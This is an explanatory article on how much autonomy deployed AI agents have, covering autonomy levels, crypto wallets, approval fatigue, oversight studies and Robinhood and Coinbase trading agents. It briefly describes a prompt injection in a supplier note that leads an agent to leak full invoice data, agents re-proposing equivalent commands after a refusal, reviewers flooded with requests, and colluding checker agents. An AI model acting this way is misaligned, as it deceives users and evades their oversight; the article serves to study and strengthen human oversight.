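# The Autonomy of Deployed AI Agents, from Assistants That Ask First to Unattended Crypto Traders

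## What an AI agent is and how its autonomy is graded

An AI agent is a system built on one or more AI models that uses tools to act, for example by placing an order or running code. A chatbot without tools can advise its user to sell some bitcoin, while an agent with access to the user's trading account can sell it. People use agents to write software, run small shops and trade crypto assets, and these agents differ widely in how much they do without a person's input. Some propose an action and wait for an answer. Others act alone within a budget, and a few control a crypto wallet and trade day and night without anyone checking the individual trades.

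This difference is usually called autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. Crypto trading is a good case for studying it because trades go through quickly, the markets never close, and a mistaken payment usually can't be recovered. Coding agents are a useful comparison because their makers have documented them in detail and a programmer can undo many of their mistakes.

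Researchers and companies disagree on what counts as an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines an agent as a language model that directs its own steps and tool use. An assistant that waits for permission at every step would hardly meet OpenAI's definition. Lassiter and Bent instead list five properties that a system can have to varying degrees: autonomy, interaction with its surroundings, learning, pursuit of goals and consistency over time. Treating autonomy as a matter of degree suits a comparison better, since a definition that requires independence would exclude the least autonomous systems. Confusion about agents also affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which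 users were unsure what an agent could do and how far it would go on a given instruction, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

### The agent cycle

Hannah Moran of Anthropic offers a short, workable definition of agents as "models using tools in a loop". The programmer Willison (2025) recorded it at a company conference, after a series of talks had used the word "agent" dozens of times without explaining it.

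*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's machine assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints the contents of a file. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user instruction.

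The model only produces text, and the software around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions. When the model requests a command, the harness can run it at once, ask the user first or refuse. Most differences in autonomy between agents depend on which of these the harness does and when. The harness's limits may not cover everything the agent can reach. Codex, for example, confines its own command-line tool to a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools other suppliers plug into Codex have to enforce their own limits.

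The prompt grows with every pass, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both replace a long history with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear when this happens, and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file. If a trading agent manages its history the same way, an instruction typed into a chat on Monday, such as "never sell more than $1,000 a day", could be lost by Friday.

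Agents also differ in what starts and ends the cycle. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Delba de Oliveira and Michael Segner sort these arrangements by what the user hands over. In ordinary use, a person writes a prompt, the agent works until the model judges the task complete, and the person checks the result. A user can instead set a goal and a maximum number of attempts, and a second model then tests whether the agent has met the goal and sends it back to work if not. A timer can start the cycle every five minutes. An event can also start it with no person present, and the routine then runs until somebody turns it off. The loop itself is the same in each case, so an agent that runs at intervals through the night to compare prices is the same kind of machine as a coding assistant that answers one question, except that a timer starts it instead of a person.

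### Wallets, keys and final transfers

A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and transfers that many computers maintain together, with no bank in charge. A bitcoin owner's phone or laptop stores only a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from an account on the ledger. Using the key to authorise a transaction is called signing, and anyone on the network can check that a signature came from the right key without seeing the key. A wallet is the software or device that manages keys and produces signatures.

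Many blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that can hold and move assets by their own rules. A smart contract runs only when a transaction calls it, and the network then enforces what the code says. A wallet can be a smart contract, which lets its owner write in limits such as a daily spending cap.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, compares private keys with the credentials software normally uses to access online services. A service can limit a credential to certain operations and cancel it later. A private key is cruder, because whoever has it controls the assets.

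No one can reverse a confirmed crypto transfer. The network's computers only add to the ledger, and removing a transaction they have agreed on would break the rules they use to reach agreement. No intermediary company can order a refund. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, says people who pay with crypto usually get their money back only if the recipient returns it, whereas credit and debit card companies have a process for disputing charges. Money sent by wire transfer or payment app is also hard to get back, according to Military Consumer's *Did someone insist you pay them cryptocurrency*, a US government advice page.

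This makes some of a trading agent's errors much worse than others. An agent that sells too much bitcoin can buy it back at the current price, losing only the fees and any rise in the price since the sale. But if it sends bitcoin to the wrong address, the user can recover it only if whoever holds the key to that address chooses to return it. If nobody holds the key, the bitcoin is lost.

It also matters who holds the private keys. Many people keep their crypto assets at an exchange, a company that holds customers' assets and matches their orders. The exchange then has the keys, and the agent trades with a credential that the user can cancel. The agent's access to signing becomes the central question only when it works with the user's own wallet or one of its own. Alqithami divides the work of such an agent into six stages: it observes the market and the account, interprets what it finds,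 plans a transaction, obtains authorisation, signs and submits the transaction, and verifies the result. Authorisation is the last stage at which a person or a rule can prevent a loss, because the later stages only carry out the transaction and check its result.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers graded machines by the role they leave to people long before AI agents existed. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT described ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. SAE International, an engineering standards body, has graded driving automation from 0 to 5 since 2014.

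*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents. It defines five levels by the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

At level 1, the user is the operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. The agent may make suggestions unprompted, but it acts only when the user asks or agrees. Microsoft Copilot is one of the examples Feng and colleagues give, and "co-pilot" is a convenient name for any assistant at this level. They think this level suits work in which mistakes are serious and expertise matters.

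With a level 2 agent, the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan, divide up the tasks and work in parallel, and both can see a record of progress. The user can edit anything the agent has produced and take over its work at any moment. Level 2 involves more back-and-forth conversation than any other level.

At level 3, the agent takes over the planning and most of the execution. The user acts as a consultant, whom the agent asks for information it lacks, such as personal preferences. The user can pause the agent, comment, and request changes to completed work, but may not be able to take control directly.

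At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or needs approval for an action with serious consequences. The user can specify which actions require approval before the work begins. In Feng and colleagues' example of writing a report, a level 3 agent may ask what the report should look like, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

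At level 5 the user only observes. The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles on its own. The user can read a log of its activity but can influence it only by using an emergency off-switch, which can be any means of halting a running agent. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues gave two examples of this level, Voyager and The AI Scientist, both of them research systems. They doubted that the benefits of such agents outweigh the risks in most cases.

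### One trade at every level

Suppose a user wants to keep a portfolio half in bitcoin and half in dollars. Bitcoin's price has risen, so the portfolio now holds $6,000 in bitcoin and $4,000 in dollars. Ignoring fees, restoring the even split requires selling $1,000 of bitcoin. The trade could go as follows.

| Level and user's role | Who notices the imbalance | Who decides on the sale | Who approves it | How the user can intervene |
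|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user, perhaps after a hint from the agent | The user; the agent works out the amount when asked | The user, who places the order or tells the agent to | By not going ahead |
| 2, collaborator | Either | Both, in a plan they draw up together | The user, in agreeing to the plan | By changing the order or placing it by hand |
| 3, consultant | The agent | The agent, after asking about matters such as tax or timing | The user reviews the plan, without signing off each order | By pausing the agent or requesting a change |
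| 4, approver | The agent | The agent | The user, if the sale meets a condition set beforehand; otherwise nobody | By refusing the sale when asked |
| 5, observer | The agent | The agent | Nobody | By switching the agent off |

The first row has a human in the loop in the strict sense, meaning that a person must act before the agent's action takes effect. If the user is asleep, the portfolio stays at 60/40 until morning, which may lose or save money depending on how bitcoin's price moves overnight.

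The outcome in the fourth row depends on which sales the user has asked to approve. A user who has asked to approve every sale above $500 will get a message and can say no. If the threshold is $2,000, the agent sells the $1,000 of bitcoin without asking anyone, just as a level 5 agent would. For this trade, both agents are unattended, meaning that they keep acting while no person reviews their actions before they take effect. A level 4 agent can therefore run unattended for weeks if none of its actions meet the user's conditions for approval.

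Even when an agent must ask for approval, the requirement may achieve little. Feng and colleagues worry that users may lose interest and approve whatever appears, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also caution against reading the levels as a ranking of danger. A safety test might pass a level 4 agent because it fails to earn money on its own, and flag a level 5 agent because it succeeds. Feng and colleagues argue that the two agents carry similar risks if the level 4 agent needed only a single click of approval to succeed.

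The off-switch in the last row can stop only future trades. If a user reads the log an hour after the agent sells the bitcoin and dislikes the sale, shutting the agent down won't reverse it.

### Autonomy, capability and permissions

People often confuse an agent's autonomy with its capability, which is how well it performs its tasks, and its permissions, which are the tools, accounts and funds it can use. Separating the three makes much of the argument about agents clearer.

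Feng and colleagues' central claim is that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can work alone on a simple, well-defined job. The $1,000 sale, for example, needs only arithmetic that a spreadsheet can do, and a program with a single rule (sell when bitcoin passes 55 per cent of the portfolio) could manage such a portfolio for years without consulting its owner. Feng and colleagues concede that capability has some influence, since people are unlikely to leave an agent alone for long with work it keeps getting wrong.

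For high autonomy with narrow permissions, Feng and colleagues offer an agent that runs continuously in the background and handles large volumes of calculations without supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator. It never asks, and it can hardly do any harm beyond a wrong sum. (They call the tools side of the distinction "agency".)

Claude Code in its Manual mode is the reverse case. It asks before it edits a file or runs a command, but once the user agrees, it can run any command the user could, including those that delete files or publish software. With a keyboard shortcut, the user can switch to Auto mode and no longer has to approve each action. Instead, a classifier, a separate program that screens the agent's actions, blocks the ones it rates as risky. According to Anthropic, recent versions start in Auto mode. Switching from Manual to Auto sharply increases the agent's autonomy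 without changing the model or the files and accounts it can reach. Anthropic calls these settings "permission modes", which may be confusing because they set how much the agent does without asking, not what it can reach.

A dollar limit can restrict either an agent's permissions or its autonomy. If a rebalancing agent's permissions cap trades at $500, a $1,000 sale fails whether or not the user is awake. If $500 is instead the threshold above which the agent needs approval, the sale waits until the user approves it. Unlike the threshold, the cap doesn't depend on the user's attention or judgment, so it still protects someone who is tired or has been deceived.

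The separation has limits because a new tool can create situations in which an agent ought to ask but its designers never considered whether it should. Feng and colleagues therefore propose that an outside body certify an agent's maximum level, and that the certificate lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings change. A level describes an agent in a particular configuration, and determining the level of agents already in use is itself a research problem.

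### Five patterns on blockchains

A second scale, for agents that deal with blockchains, is based on the agent's authority over transactions. Alqithami distinguishes five patterns in the systems and studies he surveyed.

In the first, read-only analysis, the agent looks up balances, prices and past transactions and reports on them. For example, it could tell the user that the portfolio is split 60/40. It cannot move funds, but a user who acts on a false report can still lose money.

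An agent of the second pattern prepares transactions for the user to sign or decline. It drafts the $1,000 sale, runs it on a simulated copy of the blockchain, and shows the user a preview of the result. Safety depends on the preview being clear and the user understanding it, which Alqithami considers a weakness when previews are long and technical or markets are moving fast.

Delegated execution is the third pattern, and the first in which the agent can trade by itself. The user's funds sit in a smart contract, and the agent gets a temporary key that works only within set limits, such as one trading venue, two assets, $1,000 a day and an expiry date at the end of the month. (Wallets of this kind exist mainly on Ethereum and similar blockchains, so the bitcoin would be held as a token that tracks its price.) If the agent tries to sell $1,001 in a day, the contract blocks the trade, even if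 the agent is confused or compromised. Alqithami calls this benefit "bounded loss". The loss is bounded only as far as the rules are complete and the contract's code is free of bugs. A rule that limits the agent to a trusted venue but doesn't restrict what it may do there can leave a gap.

In the fourth pattern, autonomous signing, the agent constructs, signs and submits transactions without approval for each one, usually through a separate signing service that protects the key. Rules can still apply, but many now run in software off the blockchain, where they are easier to adapt and easier for an intruder to bypass. Alqithami calls this the most powerful and riskiest pattern for a single agent and considers an immediately accessible kill switch essential. He recommends that applications managing significant sums start with the second or third pattern.

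These four patterns progress by how much the agent is permitted to do, and that order matches the levels of Feng and colleagues only loosely. A read-only agent can watch a portfolio for months without any contact with its user, so it has a great deal of autonomy but no power to trade. An agent that prepares transactions may draft a sale that the user thought up, which is level 1, or it may run the entire strategy and ask the user only for signatures, which makes the user an approver at level 4.

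The fifth pattern, multi-agent workflows, does not belong on the same scale as the other four. In these workflows, one agent proposes a transaction, others check it, and another agent with no discretion carries it out once enough checkers have agreed. Alqithami's summary table ranks the patterns by increasing authority and risk and puts this one last, but his detailed discussion presents the division of roles as a remedy for the concentration of power in a single agent that signs alone. The second reading is more convincing. A multi-agent workflow is an arrangement of agents, each of which can have wide or narrow permissions and more or less autonomy. In the rebalancing case, one agent could propose the $1,000 sale and a second could check the amount, while the user still signed the transaction.

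If no person keeps the authority to sign, the arrangement can look more supervised than it is. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the request, human or AI, so the "approver" of a level 4 agent may be another agent, with no person involved. The protection the checkers offer then depends on how independent they are. Alqithami names collusion as the main danger and suggests using different operators and financial penalties to counter it. Agents can also fail together without colluding, because many run on similar language models, and a checker with the same blind spot as the proposer will approve the same bad trade.

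## Assistants that ask before every action

An assistant that asks before every action has a human in the loop in the strict sense. When the agent proposes the $1,000 bitcoin sale, the software around it pauses and shows the user a summary, such as "Sell $1,000 of BTC at the market price". The software places the order only if the user accepts.

The user sees a description of the action, so the check is only as good as that description and the attention the user gives it. The user can refuse, but agents are designed to look for another approach when that happens, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests. The next prompt may propose a different command with much the same effect.

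### Two assistants in use

The crypto exchange Coinbase announced an AI investment adviser, Coinbase Advisor, on 16 June 2026. It is rolling out to US Coinbase One subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Expands App With AI Investment Adviser and Developer Platform*. Advisor reads a user's portfolio and account history and suggests trades in a chat, including sales at a loss that lower the user's tax bill, according to the crypto news site The Defiant.

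Coinbase promises on its product page that "every action requires your approval". Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), a regulatory filing that serves as a summary for retail clients, supports this. It describes the advice as "non-discretionary", meaning that the firm has no authority to trade for the client. Clients alone are responsible for making the recommended trades. This puts Advisor at level 1, consistent with the crypto newsletter Bankless calling it "the co-pilot".

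According to the same filing, Coinbase Advisors periodically reviews the language model's output but does not monitor clients' accounts, so the client is the only person sure to look at a particular trade before it happens. The firm charges nothing for the advice, but its sister companies earn money when clients trade and may share that revenue with it, which the firm acknowledges in the filing as a conflict of interest. A careful user has to ask whether a trade is worth making as well as whether the details are right. Approval works better for catching mistakes in the details, such as a sale of $10,000 that should have been $1,000, than for catching a bad forecast, which a user has little chance of spotting.

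Claude Code in Manual mode also waits for approval, but a programmer has far more to approve than an investor does. Some users of coding agents would face hundreds of prompts per session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files.

### What a check is worth

How much asking before every action reduces errors depends on the reviewer. Suppose a hypothetical agent takes 50 actions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. Without review, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors cuts the risk per action to 0.1% and the chance of at least one error to 4.9%. A tired reviewer who catches only 30% cuts that chance to 29.6%.

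The chance of at least one uncaught error in n actions is 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n, where p is the chance of an error in each action and c is the share of errors the reviewer catches. The last column below shows the result for a long coding session.

| Reviewer (illustrative) | Errors caught | Risk left per action | At least one error in 50 actions | At least one error in 500 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
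| None | 0% | 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| Attentive | 90% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Tired | 30% | 0.7% | 29.6% | 97.0% |

Over 500 actions, the attentive reviewer ends up about where an unchecked agent was after 50.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the reviewer is equally alert throughout, and neither is quite true. An agent that has misread its user's goal will probably get several actions wrong, and whatever fooled the reviewer the first time will probably do so again. When errors cluster in this way, fewer sessions contain any, but those that do contain more. The average number of errors per 50 actions is the same whether or not errors are independent: 0.5 with no reviewer, 0.05 with the attentive one and 0.35 with the tired one. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, though one wrong transfer can do more harm than a hundred wrong file edits.

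### How many errors people catch

Two experiments from 2026 put real reviewers somewhere between the attentive and the tired one.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, took 113 people from outside the software industry through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. An agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who were asked to approve or reject every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones, but also 40.3% of the others. The 40.3% probably overstates their mistakes, because some of them may have welcomed the extra help. For example, 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the figure drops to 32%.

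Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the prompt itself affects decisions. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
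| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers who saw only a short description caught 45% of the unsafe requests. By the earlier calculation, that would leave a 24% chance of at least one error in 50 actions. With the best display, volunteers caught about 76%, which would lower the chance to 11%. However, 50 decisions would take roughly 28 minutes instead of 14, and the volunteers found the work markedly more demanding and refused about one harmless request in seven instead of one in twelve. The benefit of the last display over the full log is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs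 from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

Bad requests were probably far more common in both experiments than they are in ordinary use, which may have kept people on their guard. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. But no participant could lose real money, and people might read more carefully when real money is at risk.

### The 93 per cent figure

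Users of Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, and an attentive user would accept nearly all of it, so the high rate does not necessarily mean that users have stopped reading the prompts.

If 70 of 1,000 prompts propose something the user should refuse, a perfect reviewer refuses exactly those 70 and accepts 93%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 70 prompts at random also accepts 93%, but stops only about five of the 70 bad actions. The acceptance rate therefore can't be used to distinguish the two reviewers without a separate count of the bad proposals each one accepted.

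Planted errors would be a better test of whether reviewers are paying attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer notices, a method airports already use to test baggage screeners. They also suggest tracking the time spent on each review. Reviewers may be paying less attention if that time falls while the acceptance rate stays the same, or if it doesn't rise when the agent's work becomes more complicated.

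### Approval fatigue

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) offers more direct evidence that people stop reading permission prompts. Of the 16 people screened for its study, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button simply to make prompts go away. The sample is small and the habits are self-reported. The file-damage reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggest that such habits have consequences. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases, and in 80 of those the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Since the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

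Repeated approval is also easy to mistake for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that users may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. A product that loosened its checks after many approvals could be giving the agent more freedom because the user had stopped paying attention.

Fatigue is probably only part of the explanation. In Yan's experiment, a second group of participants set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This reduced the prompts they had to answer from 18 to an average of 10.9. Yet they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered every prompt, the opposite of what we would expect if the number of prompts were the main problem. The comparison is loose, because their rules had already filtered the requests, and the session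 lasted only about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough to tire anyone. Still, people can approve bad requests without being tired. Participants in both groups felt in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well the check is working.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if a reviewer's fatigue grows with the number of requests. Up to a point, asking the reviewer about more actions makes the system safer. Beyond that point, the harm from lost attention outweighs the benefit of each extra request, and safety declines. Turan presents this modeled result as a reason to run a study with people.

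Asking a reviewer about fewer actions can catch more errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors when asked about the ten riskiest actions out of 50, but only 30% when asked about all 50. If 80% of the errors are among the riskiest ten, the reviewer catches 72% of all errors with the shorter list and 30% with the full one. The shorter list is better as long as it contains more than a third of the errors. But someone has to decide which actions are riskiest, and people disagree about that. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for Turan reached an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

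In Turan's model, an attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by sending so many requests that a malicious one is approved with the rest. Some developers now leave approvals to a second AI model, which doesn't get tired, though Anthropic acknowledges that such a model will miss some errors.

### Summaries that hide what matters

An alert reviewer can still approve a bad action if the prompt leaves out the reason it is bad. Most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only "Allow this action?", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine to a programmer, but it runs whatever code is in the file, which the command itself doesn't show.

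The same can happen when every detail in the prompt is accurate. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A supplier's note contains a hidden prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent that reads it follow an outsider's instructions. The agent follows them and copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know what the agent put into the file several steps earlier to see the problem.

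A trading assistant could cause similar trouble through a series of small orders. Each might seem reasonable when the user is asked to approve it, but together they could put most of the portfolio into one risky token. A prompt that showed the resulting portfolio would help more than one that showed only the order.

Showing users everything an agent has done does not ensure that they catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser, with 12 participants each. In the first, participants had the full record of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. They found it long and repetitive, and they missed errors in it. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed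 only two. Participants and the agent together miscalculated the savings from annual aquarium passes in ten of 12 attempts.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. The results suggest that a well-organized explanation can make a bad proposal more convincing, but they apply only partly to approving a trade beforehand, because the groups were small and the participants were checking answers after the fact.

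### Losing the skill to judge

Even a clear prompt is of little use to a person who can't judge the answer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents makes people worse at supervising them: "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less ready for the rare emergency that requires a person to step in.

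They argue that an agent's user must both get the task done and supervise the agent, which produces material to review faster than anyone can read it. In their account, users therefore fall back on quick judgments and tend to agree with a suggestion they saw before forming their own view. As users do less of the work themselves, their knowledge of it fades and they notice fewer errors. This gives them less reason to step in, so they get even less practice.

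Mitchell and colleagues support this claim with research on skill loss among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy, an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, and programmers' complaints about the tedium of supervising agents. Most of this evidence comes from related tasks. It makes the decline plausible, but measuring it would require testing the same people before and after months of approving agents' actions.

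The closest evidence on agents comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which reports interviews with 17 developers in mid-2025. (Passi also co-wrote the Mitchell paper.) The developers rarely watched their agents at work. Many treated a sensible plan as proof that the agent had followed it, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several found the agent's code harder to check than code they had written themselves. In unfamiliar areas, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who had known the programming language Go for barely a month, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

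One developer still read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would ask how the code behaved. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts others took in reviewing as necessary because nobody could check all the work in full. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews can't establish whether anyone's skills had declined. But experienced people were approving work they didn't fully understand, and a newcomer who relies on Coinbase Advisor to choose derivatives may be even less able to judge what they are approving.

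Mitchell and colleagues also worry about the longer-term effects if developers use approvals as a training signal. A tired user's careless "yes" would count as success, so training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval even more likely. They don't claim to have observed this.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is stronger than the second, since users may learn a good deal about a particular agent's habits even as it improves. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations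 would help, but point out that these can be wrong, that people often don't read them closely, and that no display can make up for an exhausted or unqualified reviewer.

Their remedies include having users write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, reviewing related actions in one batch, taking breaks, and regularly doing the work without AI. Several depend on an employer, who can rotate reviewers and make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't profit from it. A private investor approving trades at home has no one to rotate with and hopes to profit from them, so most of the help would have to come from the product's design. The easiest remedy to build into a trading app is recording the user's own view first. The app could ask how much bitcoin the user wants to hold before showing its recommendation.

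### Choosing what to ask about

If human reviewers have limited attention, it makes sense to reserve it for the decisions that matter most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of every action as "already showing strain" and cites Microsoft's view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding when an agent should ask the user to check its work. The method weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo everything that followed. In a test with 48 people, checks at the points it selected cut the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The saving depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Zhou and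 colleagues had in mind agents that failed most long tasks, and a more reliable agent would justify fewer checks.

The method also assumes that the user can redo the work, which is reasonable for code or a spreadsheet but not for an irreversible crypto transfer. For such a transfer, the check has to come before the wallet signs, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts state whether the user can undo an action. A trading assistant built that way could prepare reports and draft orders without interrupting the user, and ask for permission only when money is about to leave the account.

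## Agents that trade alone within limits the user sets

A platform can also ask for approval only once, before the agent starts. The user decides how much money the agent may use and what strategy it should follow, and the agent chooses and places the trades without further permission. Several large retail platforms adopted this arrangement in 2026. Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, opened its platform to AI agents on 27 May, and Coinbase did so on 11 June. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the brokers eToro and Public also let customers connect agents. *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* (The Block, 2026) reports that the crypto exchanges Gemini and OKX do too.

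A user who approves a budget makes far fewer decisions than one who approves every trade. But the budget then has to limit the losses from the agent's mistakes, so the user's protection depends on exactly which trades the limits cover and who enforces them.

### Robinhood's Agentic Trading

To use Agentic Trading, a Robinhood customer opens a separate account and moves some money into it. The agent, which might be Claude or ChatGPT, can trade only that money. According to Robinhood's launch statement (2026), the customer gets a push notification whenever the agent trades, can follow its activity in a live feed, and can disconnect it by tapping a button.

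The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI agents to outside services. Anthropic developed it in 2024, according to The Defiant's *Coinbase Gives AI Agents Their Own Accounts to Trade and Pay*. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which lists the available tools and describes each one. The harness adds these to the tools in the model's prompt. When the model requests one, the harness passes the request to the company's server, which checks that the user has authorised the connection, carries out the request and returns the result.

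Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page, lists some of these tools. One reports the account's value and available cash, another simulates a stock order and returns any warnings, and others place or cancel an order. An agent told to buy $200 of a stock could check the cash, simulate the order, read the warnings and place the order. Because separate tools simulate and place orders, an agent could presumably skip the simulation.

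The separate account restricts what the agent can trade, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can still see the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The overview also warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to.

Robinhood first aimed the service at experienced users of AI. In an interview for *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents* (Roberts, 2026), Robinhood product executive Abhishek Fatehpuria called this "still a nascent phase". Four months later, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, a version inside its own app that requires no outside agent. The customer picks a model and types instructions in plain English. By default, the customer must approve every trade, but they can turn this setting off at any time. Robinhood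 also promised "Loops", standing instructions that an agent can repeat, including overnight. In mid-November, the comparison site Finder still listed Loops as coming soon.

Many customers have opened agent accounts, but they held little money in them at first. In its second-quarter results, Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 customers with over $100 million in these accounts, or roughly $1,000 each on average. By mid-November, according to Finder, about 200,000 customers had opened one, and their trades totalled more than $1.6 billion. Roberts writes that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day in late September, but Robinhood counts all uses of its tools, including price lookups. That averages about 200 uses a day for each of the 150,000 customers who then had accounts, and most were probably not trades.

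### Coinbase for Agents

Coinbase for Agents also connects an outside agent through MCP or a command-line program. The user can give the agent an isolated portfolio, which holds only the money the user puts there, or let it use the main account. In its launch announcement, Coinbase compared the arrangement to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account, which fits the isolated portfolio better than the main account.

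At launch, Coinbase said agents could trade both spot crypto, where one asset is exchanged for another immediately, and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on an asset's price. The Block, after interviewing Coinbase's head of AI product, Lincoln Murr, reported that the launch covered only spot trading. Coinbase said exact rules on trade size and total spending would follow "soon".

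AI agents can now trade alone within limits the user sets. According to Coinbase's developer documentation from early December, a user can cap the value of each order and the total value of all orders in any 24-hour period. Coinbase's servers check every new or edited order against both caps and reject any that would exceed either one. A cap of zero pauses the agent's orders. The caps are optional, and if the user sets none, the agent can place an order of any size the account can fund.

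The agent also cannot withdraw crypto or cash from Coinbase, except to pay approved suppliers for market data, with each payment limited to about $5. This rules out a mistaken transfer to a stranger, such as the one made by Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own wallet.

The platforms' current terms differ most in the assets they allow:

| | Robinhood | Coinbase, isolated portfolio | Coinbase, main portfolio |
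|---|---|---|---|
| Money the agent can trade | The separate account | The isolated portfolio | The main trading balance |
| Assets | Stocks, options and crypto | Spot crypto only | Spot crypto, US stocks and futures |
| Caps on orders | For in-app agents, a limit on trade size, as Roberts reports | Optional, per order and per 24 hours | Optional, per order and per 24 hours |
| Approval of each trade | On by default for in-app agents; still rolling out for outside agents | Depends on the AI assistant | Depends on the AI assistant |

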